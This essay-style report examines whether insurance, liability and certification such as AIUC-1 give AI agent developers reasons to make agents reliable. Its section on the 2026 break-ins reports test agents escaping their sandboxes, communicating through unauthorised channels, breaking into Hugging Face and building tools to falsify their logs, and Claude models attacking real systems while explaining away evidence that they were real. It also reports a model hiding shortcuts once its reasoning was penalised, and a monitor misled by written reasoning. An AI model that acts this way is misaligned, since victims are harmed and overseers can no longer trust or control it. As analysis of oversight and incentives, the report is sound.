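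A *λ* of 0.05 may be too low to keep an insurer solvent. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, premiums covered claims and administrative costs only about 24% of the time with a *λ* of 0.3, and about 80% of the time with a *λ* of 1. The premium for the database agent would be $335,000 with a *λ* of 0.3 and $965,000 with a *λ* of 1, and many customers would go without insurance at those prices. The simulation leaves out the insurer's own capital and any reinsurance, so a real insurer could charge less, but it would still need a good estimate of the worst losses.

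### An experiment with simulated customers

Xu and colleagues would price each job separately, because the same action can be harmless for one customer and disastrous for another. Their software works from a trace, a record of the agent's messages and the tools it used. It scores each action by how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the job it comes, and how clearly a loss could be blamed on it. The difficulty of undoing an action multiplies the rest of its score, so an action with nothing to undo, such as reading a file, scores zero.

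The software combines these scores with the customer's details to estimate the expected claim:

*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here, *p* is the chance of a loss, *v* reflects how clearly the agent caused it, and *ρ* is the share the customer keeps. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the policy limit. Suppose a job has a 2% chance of causing a $120,000 loss, *v* is 0.8, the customer keeps 10%, the deductible is $20,000 and the limit is $500,000. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $1,440.

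To test the method, the researchers simulated 25,000 jobs for four types of customer, including a read-only analyst and a financial-operations team. When the price depended only on which AI product the customer used, it differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job. When the price was based on the customer, task and trace, the average error fell to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, which pushed up the price for everyone else.

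This result is less impressive than it looks, because the "true" losses came from the researchers' own rules, not from insurance claims. The rules calculated each loss from the customer, task and trace, and the more accurate pricing method used the same information. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sampled loss labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are sensible, but their agreement doesn't confirm the dollar amounts, which the researchers based on public incidents. The price also reflected what the agent did during the job, which an insurer quoting a yearly premium in advance wouldn't know.

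The scores predicted real outcomes much less well. Given one coding run that went wrong and one that didn't, they would rank the bad run as riskier about 64% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools used reached about 68%. Xu and colleagues prefer their simpler score because a customer or a claims handler can see the reasons behind it, which is a fair reason to use it in a dispute over price. But an insurer would need better predictions before it could confidently charge one vendor far more than another.

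In another test, on 1,000 real traces from coding agents, the score determined when to stop the agent for human review or confine it to a safe test environment. The average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%, to about $3,100 per job. The method stopped about 19% of jobs, while a panel of AI reviewers had to stop 51% to give the same protection. Accurate premiums without these controls didn't reduce the worst losses.

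The traces were real, but the researchers assigned the customers and the losses, and assumed how much of a loss each control would prevent. The 72% is therefore an estimate of what well-aimed controls could achieve if those assumptions hold. Most of the traces also involved coding, so the result may not apply to agents that handle money or medical records.

Xu and colleagues would insure only agents with a defined role (such as reviewing documents for compliance), fixed permissions and a history of similar jobs. They don't think their method can price insurance for general-purpose agents. In their mathematical model, if the extra information improves the accuracy of prices by half as much, the insurer needs four times as many records to benefit from it. An agent whose work changes every week may never build up enough records.

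### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC-1 is AIUC's attempt to give insurers usable evidence about an agent. The January 2026 version had 49 controls in six areas, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. Aguardic, a software vendor, counts seven requirements in data and privacy (all mandatory), nine in security (some optional) and twelve in safety. The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes its own standard, summarises what each area covers. Some requirements involve testing what the agent does, some call for technical safeguards, and others concern the company's policies and procedures.

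| Area | Tests of the agent's behaviour | Technical safeguards | Policies and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | – | Limits on data access; protection against leaks between customers | Rules for data going in and out |
| Security | Attacks by outside testers | Input filters; access controls; blocks on unauthorised actions | – |
| Safety | Outside tests | Monitoring | Human review of flagged outputs |
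| Reliability | Tests for hallucinations and unauthorised tool use | Detection of unreliable outputs | – |
| Accountability | – | – | Named owners; approval processes; plans for AI failures; checks on suppliers |
| Society | – | Guardrails against use in cyberattacks | – |

Schwarcz and Wolff predicted that AI insurers would settle for symbolic safeguards. Some of AIUC-1 could prove symbolic, since a company can name an owner for its agent without making it any safer. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, notes that a vendor can't satisfy the security, safety and reliability areas with documents alone, though Mindgard sells the kind of testing those areas require. The tests for unauthorised tool use also give direct evidence of whether an agent stays within its permissions, one of the properties safety researchers want.

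Trout and colleagues compare how AIUC-1 and three other standards deal with hallucinations. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as a filter that checks answers against sources, and the agent must pass an outside evaluation. The US government's voluntary framework recommends measuring and reducing hallucinations but sets no score to reach. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard requires general checks on outputs. ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations and leaves companies to define their own checks. Of the four, only AIUC-1 makes a certificate depend on reaching set scores. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for AIUC, concede that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others and changes more often.

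The audit they recommend begins with a thorough check of the agent's safeguards, the company's procedures and its legal policies. The vendor then has time to fix any problems before a second round. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter with the latest methods, and auditors review everything again each year. A vendor that doesn't fix its problems may have to pay more or lose its cover.

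An insurer needs the scores from these tests as well as the certificate. Suppose an agent passes if no more than 5% of attacks succeed. An agent with a 4.9% rate and one with a 0.5% rate would both get the certificate, although attacks would succeed almost ten times as often against the first. Trout and colleagues propose lowering premiums for customers that share their scores and give testers deeper access. This could work even if sharing is voluntary, because the insurer could reasonably suspect that a vendor that withholds its scores has poor ones.

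### What repeated runs add

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, which could also help an insurer. Suppose one agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, such as refunds for group bookings, while another has a 10% chance of failing at any task. Both score about 90% on a single run. If the insurer runs every task five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 90% of the tasks, but the second on only about 59%.

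Suppose each agent does 10,000 tasks a year and is expected to fail 1,000 of them, at $50 per failure, so each has an expected loss of $50,000. The insurer can require the patterned agent's owner to send group bookings to a human, which removes almost all of the loss. Removing a tenth of the erratic agent's tasks would still leave an expected loss of $45,000. Repeated runs therefore help the insurer choose a policy's conditions as well as its price.

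An agent can be consistent and still unreliable, for example if it gives every customer the same wrong fare. Repeating an identical task also doesn't show what happens when a customer words the request differently or a tool returns an error. Trout and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing faults to test this. In a system of several agents, a tester might corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others notice the error or act on it.

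### Whether the tested agent is the one at work

A vendor that updates its agent every week releases about 13 versions between quarterly tests, and the testers may see only one of them. The model's developer can also change the model underneath the agent. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it a week later because it was reinforcing some users' delusions. A quarterly test could easily have missed that update.

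The deployer can also change the agent, perhaps by switching off a filter, giving it access to another database or using it for a new kind of work. An agent that passed its tests as a customer-service assistant might gradually start giving financial advice. Trout and colleagues want model developers and cloud companies, with their customers' cooperation, to share records that would reveal such changes. The records could show which model the agent uses, whether its filters are on, how often it takes high-impact actions, and whether it stops for human approval when it should.

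Such records would show an insurer when to test the agent again. They would also give the insurer far more information than an annual questionnaire, at little extra cost to the customer. But the insurer would depend for its data on the developers, who could decide what to record and share.

Vendors can also tune an agent to the test, which could inflate improvements like the 90% drop in failure rates that Kvist described. Suppose 250 of 1,000 possible attacks on an agent work. An auditor tries 200 attacks, 50 of which succeed, and the vendor then blocks 45 of those. When the auditor repeats the same 200 attacks, the success rate has fallen from 25% to 2.5%. But if the vendor blocked nothing else, 205 of the 1,000 attacks would still work, and about 50 of 200 new ones would succeed. A second round of testing is therefore much more informative if it uses attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

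Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this problem to grow as agents take on longer jobs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that agents can meet a measurable target while missing what people wanted, and that people have too little time to check all the work. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because both may have the same blind spots. Their argument rests on an economic model rather than tests of agents or insurers, but it applies to Trout and colleagues' plan, which relies on automated tests to make underwriting affordable for smaller customers.

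### Whether test scores predict claims

The best check on these methods would be to group insured agents by test score and compare their claims per task a year later. If high-scoring agents led to clearly lower claims, insurers would have good reason to base prices on the scores.

Cyber insurance offers some indirect evidence that insurers can learn to choose customers well. Trout and colleagues studied loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, at the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The best-performing quarter of these groups averaged 29% over several years, more than 20 percentage points below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the groups widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims surged. Trout and colleagues argue that better pricing can't explain all of this, and that the best insurers also chose safer customers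 and helped them improve.

Sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap, though, even if luck causes much of it. With only five insurers in each quartile, a few large claims could make a big difference. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers stayed ahead every year. Trout and colleagues also point to two specialists, Beazley and Corvus, that combine insurance with security services and report similarly low loss ratios. They cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made the insured companies safer, or picked companies that were already safer.

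For AI agents, outsiders can't yet make even these comparisons. Romanosky could study cyber insurers' pricing because many of them had filed their formulas with state regulators. According to Hinton, Romanosky and Robinson found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy with those regulators by the time of their report. Insurers that sell AI policies without such filings can compare their own test scores with their claims, but a vendor deciding whether to pay for a safer agent has to take their word for how much the scores affect the price.

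## Whether hidden, rare and shared failures enter the price

Even if test scores predict claims well, a price based on claims leaves out failures that never lead to a claim. An agent's mistake may go unnoticed, or cause so much damage that the policy covers only a small part of it. Insurers may also refuse to cover a fault that could affect thousands of customers at once.

### Failures nobody notices

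People can claim for a loss only if someone notices it and connects it to the agent. Suppose an agent does 200,000 tasks a year and fails on 2% of them. People notice half of the failures, and each of these leads to a $400 claim. Claims therefore arise from 1% of tasks and cost $800,000 a year.

The vendor can cut claims to 0.5% of tasks either by halving the number of failures or by halving the share of failures that people notice.

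| | Failures | Noticed | Unnoticed | Cost of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $800,000 |
| Half as many failures | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $400,000 |
| Half the share noticed | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | $400,000 |

An insurer that sets its price from claims would charge the same premium in both cases. If an unnoticed failure also costs somebody $400, the second approach leaves $1.2 million of losses uncompensated, three times as much as the first. The vendor could reduce complaints without intending to deceive anyone, for example by making the agent sound more confident or by no longer showing customers a log of its work.

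A more honest agent can cost more to insure. If this agent reported all its own errors, people would notice all 4,000 failures, and at $400 each the claims would double to $1.6 million. But a prompt report can also make a mistake cheaper to fix, since a company may be able to reverse a wrong refund within the hour. In this example, honesty lowers the premium only if it brings the average cost of a failure below $200. That seems achievable for refunds but harder for leaked medical records, because a company can't undo a leak.

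An insurer could tell the two approaches apart by giving the agent tasks with known answers and comparing the agent's reports with what it did. But the insurer pays less when errors stay hidden, so the deployer has more reason to buy such a test.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a similar effect inside a model. A training run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

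The comparison with insurance holds only in part, because Google's penalty acted directly on the model during training. A premium changes perhaps once a year and acts on a company's managers, who can choose to fix the failures and may have other reasons to do so. The two are much more alike if the vendor trains its agent on complaints or claims. The training would then correct only the failures that people had noticed, and it might reward the agent for making other failures harder to spot.

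Google gave the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An insurer could adopt a similar rule by not raising a vendor's premium for errors that the agent promptly reported. The insurer would have to recover the cost of those claims from its other customers, and a rival that didn't do this might charge them less.

### Losses above the policy limit

Suppose one agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and another has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss. Under a policy with a $5 million limit, the insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year for either agent, although the expected harm is $50,000 for the first and $5 million for the second. A charge for the worst outcomes, like the one Xu and colleagues add, would also be the same for both agents, because the insurer can lose at most $5 million on either.

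The second agent's vendor could buy a $200,000 safeguard that limited the damage to $5 million. The safeguard would prevent $4.95 million of expected harm a year but wouldn't change the premium. A very rich vendor would still buy it, since it would otherwise have to pay the remaining $495 million itself. A vendor with $10 million in assets can lose only that much above the limit, so the safeguard would save it an expected $100,000, which is less than the safeguard costs.

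The insurer rewards a vendor for making the loss less likely, even if the expected harm rises. If the first agent's vendor halved the chance of a loss but let the possible damage grow from $5 million to $500 million, its expected claims would fall to $25,000, but the expected harm would be 50 times as large.

Higher limits would bring more of the second agent's expected harm into the price. Trout and colleagues found AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. With that limit, the second agent would have expected claims of $500,000, ten times the first agent's but only a tenth of the harm it can be expected to cause. Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need limits ten or a hundred times as high, and that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

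Insurers can also underprice a rare loss that falls within the policy limit, because a few years of claims may not include one. Until such a loss happens, an insurer that ignores the risk can charge less than its rivals and look just as financially sound.

Some losses are too large for any private insurer. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to cover, with some strain, catastrophes that cost up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They consider larger catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, almost uninsurable without government help. Weil's proposal for punitive damages is one attempt to charge developers for this part of the risk.

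### One fault in thousands of agents

Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects 10 claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 1 in 500, so $20 million will almost always be enough to pay them.

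Now suppose all 1,000 deployers use the same model, and their losses come only from a 1% chance each year that the model fails everywhere. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year. But it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails, and it would have to save $10 million a year for a century to cover that. Insuring more customers who use the same model would only increase the loss when it fails.

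The real market is somewhere between these cases. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together provide the models for over 80% of deployments. If 300 of the insurer's 1,000 customers used a faulty model, their claims could reach $300 million. According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once.

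An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by covering houses in different regions, but that works less well for software. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across many industries and countries. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* gives the example of an outage at a large technology provider in November 2025, which cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. The outage shows how much customers can lose when a shared supplier fails, although it did not involve an AI model giving wrong answers.

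Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a single developer's failure might do less damage than this suggests. Each developer offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most companies that build agents keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model goes offline, because everybody notices, but it helps much less when the model keeps running and gives slightly worse answers, because nobody knows to switch.

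Different developers' models can also share weaknesses. According to a European Systemic Risk Board study cited in Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, the use of similar models can lead to correlated losses. Pocock, who co-wrote the Gallagher Re study, warns that models can become more alike when developers train them to do well on the same narrow tests. Insurers could add to this problem if they all set prices from one set of tests, because developers might then remove the same faults and leave the same gaps.

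Changes in the law can also cause shared losses. If a court suddenly made deployers liable for a new kind of harm, many of an insurer's customers could face claims at the same time. The US liability insurance market came close to collapse in the 1980s, partly because of unexpected changes in legal doctrine. Stronger liability may make companies take more care, but insurers may withdraw if they can't predict what the courts will make companies pay for.

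Large groups of agents can also fail by reacting to each other, as trading programs sometimes do in a sudden market crash. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time. They suggest that insurers fund research into automatic "circuit breakers" that would slow or isolate groups of agents behaving strangely. No failure of this kind has yet caused a catastrophic loss, so insurers have no past claims to use in estimating such a loss.

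### Why the exclusion reaches the developer too

Insurers currently deal with shared failures by keeping coverage limits low and excluding losses that originate with the model's supplier. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, for example for hallucinations, outages and other defects in the underlying model. They argue that no individual deployer can control these risks, and that an insurer that covered them without limit might go bankrupt.

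But the exclusion gives insurers less reason to care which model their customers use. Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of losses a year through model errors and $30,000 through the way the deployer set it up. Under the exclusion, the insurer expects to pay only the $30,000. If the deployer switches to a model that makes half as many errors, its uninsured losses fall by $25,000, but its premium stays the same.

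The deployer therefore still has a reason to choose a better model, if it can identify one. An insurer that covered model errors for 1,000 such deployers would save $25 million a year if they all switched. It could afford to compare models, publish ratings as US car insurers do, or help pay for a repair. An insurer that excludes model errors would gain nothing from these efforts. Standard contracts also leave most losses with the deployer, so the developer may pay nothing to either the deployer or its insurer.

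The exclusion is also hard to apply. Without detailed logs, investigators often can't tell whether a wrong refund came from the model or from the deployer's instructions. An exclusion for all hallucinations would also remove much of what customers want AI insurance to cover. Insurers could instead cover isolated errors and exclude only a fault that affects many customers, but they would have to agree on when similar errors count as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

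### The break-ins of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested how well these mechanisms deal with dangerous behaviour that causes little measurable loss.

In July, OpenAI was testing several models' ability to exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products. The agents escaped the test environment to look for the answers to their test, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, an independent investigation found that 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and 700 had joined the attack.

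Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four kinds of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on each other's goals. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents already had the answer the test checked for, but kept attacking because they wrongly believed it was not enough. Rosanes adds that the agents spent days developing tools to falsify their own activity logs.

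Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three break-ins by its Claude models on 30 July. It later found a fourth. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up had left it connected. The outcomes, as Anthropic described them in September, were:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it reached a security company's database.
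- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation, and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

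The Mythos 5 case also involved two of the properties that safety researchers want. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, so it did not report its conduct in the same way to everyone. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. But when it tested a new monitor on the record of the incident, the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that no real harm was taking place. An insurer that relied on such a monitor would have missed the most serious incident that Anthropic studied in depth.

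### What the victims could claim

A victim has nobody to claim against until somebody identifies the agents' owner, which can take months. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until four days later. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that attempts to probe Hugging Face in May went unattributed until September, when an independent researcher traced them to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's employees reportedly learned that their AI was responsible for activity involving the software repository RubyGems only after an outside group found it. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident in August, seven months after it happened.

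A victim that knows whom to blame still has to prove its losses. Ticong, in *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, advises affected companies to record their staff time, outside help and any disruption from the start. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue chose not to sue. Rosanes, writing after OpenAI published its findings in late August, found that Hugging Face had not announced an insurance claim either.

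On 29 September, a public-interest law group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation. It isn't asking for damages, and Hugging Face isn't a party, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint cites AB 316, the California law that stops companies from blaming an AI's autonomy. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

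Such an order could be a better incentive than damages here. Suppose the break-in cost Hugging Face $3 million and OpenAI paid all of it. That would cover the clean-up, but not the risk that agents with so much access could have tampered with software used by thousands of companies. A court order would give OpenAI a reason to prevent the next break-in even if that one also did little damage. But the order would apply only to OpenAI, and the group would first have to show that the staff time and money it spent responding to the hack give it the right to sue.

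Criminal law may not fill the gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the agents' actions would probably have broken US hacking law if a person had carried them out. But no person directed them, and the firm asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently.

For now, the most visible damage to OpenAI is to its reputation, and Fortune (2026) called the hack a public-relations crisis that was costing the company millions. Delangue told Fortune that constantly monitoring agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring." Insurers could require this monitoring, and some may be moving towards doing so. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* describes insurers starting to distinguish agents that humans supervise from fully autonomous ones. Philip James, a partner at the firm, told Garlick (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another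 company*, that insurers will probably cover supervised agents more readily. This would reward oversight if insurers checked that somebody was reading the logs, but not if they accepted the name of a responsible manager as proof of supervision.

### Reporting what went wrong

Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, much as US securities rules do for cyberattacks. They don't expect developers to volunteer near misses that would embarrass them. For less serious incidents, they propose a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

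A reporting duty could let insurers price in hidden failures, since they would no longer depend on victims to discover them. But companies use agents in so many industries that a detailed form could be a heavy burden, and insurers would learn little from a vague one. The EU's AI Act already requires some incident reports, though much of that information will go only to the authorities.

A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A duty to report might discourage it from looking, unless the law also required a search. Anthropic has shown that a very large search is possible. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further break-ins as serious as the four it knew about.

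### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues' main proposal for catastrophes is a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers. Each developer would pay for part of the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to inspect the other developers and share safety research with them. Similar insurers have helped the nuclear industry police itself.

A mutual with so few members would struggle to build up enough money. Suppose six developers each have a 1-in-500 chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss. Their fair premiums would total $120 million a year, so saving for one such loss would take more than 80 years. They would have to promise further payments after a disaster or find outside capital. Each would also bear only a sixth of the cost of its own disaster, unless the mutual charged riskier members more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models misbehaved in similar ways in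 2026, which suggests the members could suffer losses from the same cause.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors' money. An investor buys the bond, earns a high rate of interest, and loses some or all of the investment if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate could also show how dangerous investors think a developer is. If one developer had to pay 4 percentage points more than the rate on a safe bond and another only 2, the first would have a financial reason to find out why.

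Such a price is only as accurate as the investors' information, and developers know far more about their models than investors do. Somebody would still have to test the models and estimate the risk. Catastrophe bonds are also expensive, because investors have to put up the whole sum in advance. The bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and they could add to other insurance but probably not replace it.

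Governments could promise to pay for losses above a certain size. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers US nuclear accidents. Under that law, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. CSIS also proposes licensing independent organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers have better information.

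Supporters want such a scheme in place before a disaster. After the 11 September attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so quickly that airlines stopped flying and major building projects halted until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers and customers abandoned AI in the same way.

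The main objection is moral hazard, because developers have less reason to prevent a disaster if taxpayers will pay for most of it. Suppose an AI disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, which makes the expected loss $100 million a year. If insurers and developers covered the first $13.5 billion, their expected share would be only $1.35 million a year. A $5 million policy limit has the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

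Trout and colleagues reply that governments already bear this risk, since they can't credibly promise to let critical industries collapse. A formal scheme would at least let governments charge developers premiums and demand safeguards in return. Governments could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether models can help build weapons, which no private tester could produce. This is a good argument for a scheme that charges premiums and requires safeguards, but not for one that covers losses without doing either. Trout and colleagues note evidence that the US terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has created moral hazard.

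They also suggest making one party solely liable to victims of certain catastrophes, which would simplify insurance and could place the cost directly on the developer. But such laws usually let that party recover the money from others under a contract. A developer with terms like Microsoft's might make its customer pay, so lawmakers would have to restrict those clauses too.

As of December 2026, liability, contracts and insurance reward the four safety properties unevenly:

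| Property | Liability | Contracts | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its own errors honestly | **Weakly.** A reported error can start a lawsuit that a hidden one would have avoided. | **Rarely.** A customer can't easily check for errors the agent didn't report. | **Sometimes.** Early reports lower the premium only if they cut the cost of claims enough. |
| Stays within its permissions | **Partly.** The company pays if the breach causes a loss that the law recognises. | **Rarely so far.** Logs make a promise easy to check, but standard terms leave the risk with the customer. | **Yes, where insurers check.** They can test for unauthorised actions and make limits a condition of cover. |
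| Behaves the same when nobody is watching | **Weakly.** Someone must discover the behaviour and link it to a loss. | **Rarely.** Neither side has an easy way to measure it. | **Weakly.** Insurers gain from testing for it only if it affects claims. |
| Commits no catastrophic act | **Partly.** The company can't pay more than it has. | **Weakly.** Caps limit what a developer owes its customers, and some terms make customers cover outsiders' claims. | **Partly.** The price reflects losses only up to the policy limit, and exclusions remove many shared failures. |

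## Whether companies spend more on reliability as a result

Companies rarely publish what they spend on making AI agents reliable. Most of the evidence about companies that use agents comes from surveys that ask executives what they fear or would like to buy. The answers don't show whether those companies have changed anything about their agents.

### What deployers want

Trout and colleagues argue that companies badly want AI insurance. They write that some 60% of business leaders have slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors, and call it "no coincidence" that over 90% want insurance for its risks. But the two figures come from different surveys of different people.

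In a survey by the consultancy BCG, 60% of chief executives said they had "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions" (Apotheker, 2026, *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*). BCG surveyed 2,360 executives, mostly at companies with revenue above $500 million, and 640 of them were chief executives.

A chief executive who delays an agent may use the time to test it, or may just wait for a better model. Companies also kept spending despite the delays. According to BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), 94% would keep investing even if AI didn't pay off in 2026, and companies planned to double their AI spending to about 1.7% of revenue. BCG doesn't say how much of that would go to reliability. In another BCG survey, 61% of chief executives said their boards were rushing the move to AI.

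*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) describes the Geneva Association survey that produced the insurance figures. In February 2025 the association questioned 600 people who made or influenced insurance decisions, 100 in each of six countries. Their organisations all used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within the previous three years. More than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, but they most often wanted it for cybersecurity rather than for an agent's mistakes.

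The survey also asked how much extra respondents would pay for AI cover. More than two thirds chose at least 10% of their organisation's current insurance costs. For a company that spends $500,000 a year on insurance, that is at least $50,000 more. Jia and colleagues call this willingness "surprisingly high" and advise caution, which seems right, since answering didn't commit anyone to buying a policy.

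Stated demand for insurance shows that companies expect losses and want somebody else to bear them, but not that they are taking more care. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies thought their existing policies covered AI risks, which gives them less reason to pay for a $30,000 fix.

Some companies that expect their insurance to cover AI losses are probably right. The insurance broker Gallagher asked insurance professionals about AI losses in 2026, and a fifth said their customers had already suffered losses or made claims. Just over half of that group said insurance had covered the losses in full, and another 44% said it had covered part. Gallagher also found that controls on AI had fallen behind its use at half of organisations.

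Insurers may not be pressing these companies to improve, because an underwriter who is already satisfied with a customer's controls has little reason to ask for better ones. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one company in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys used different standards, however, and a company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without such a system.

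Insurance could also lead companies to use agents more, which could increase total harm even if the agents become more reliable. Suppose a deployer's agent does 200,000 tasks a year and fails at 200 of them. If insurance makes the deployer confident enough to triple the agent's work, and the insurer's requirements halve its failure rate, the agent will fail at 300 tasks a year. Trout and colleagues regard faster adoption as one of the main benefits of insurance, and it may well be worth the extra failures.

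### What certified vendors changed

A vendor that must pass a test to get insurance has a more direct reason to improve its agent. The most direct evidence that such tests make agents more reliable is still the 90% drop in failure rates that Kvist described, which is AIUC's own figure.

ElevenLabs passed AIUC's tests and got cover, but there is little public evidence of what it or other certified vendors had to repair first. Suppose ten vendors apply for a certificate, and six already meet the standard. The other four each spend $30,000 on repairs. All ten can advertise a safer agent, but certification has led to $120,000 of repairs, rather than the $300,000 it would have if all ten had needed them. The vendors with the best agents may also be the first to apply, because they expect to spend little on repairs.

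Without public filings, outsiders can't easily check whether certification lowered anyone's premium. Sales may matter more to a vendor than the premium. If a certificate wins it one more contract worth $120,000 a year, and half of that is profit, the first year's $60,000 profit is twice the cost of a $30,000 reliability fix, even without a premium discount. A certificate from an auditor that sells no insurance could have the same effect, unless buyers trust the certificate only because an insurer has money at stake.

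Some vendors expect buyers to care, as Andrew Lee did when looking for a policy for Tasklet. Trout and colleagues report that demand for AI cover is strongest among technology providers, companies backed by private investors, and professions such as finance, law and medicine. They also describe growing distrust between vendors and buyers' procurement teams. Certificates could plausibly become a condition of sale in these areas, but the findings don't show how many contracts already require one.

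### What Anthropic told investors

The best evidence about a developer comes from the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 for its planned stock-market listing. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risks among the 335 that describe the company's business and finances. Companies also list risks to protect themselves from shareholders who might later accuse them of hiding those risks, so a long list isn't a sign of spending on safety.

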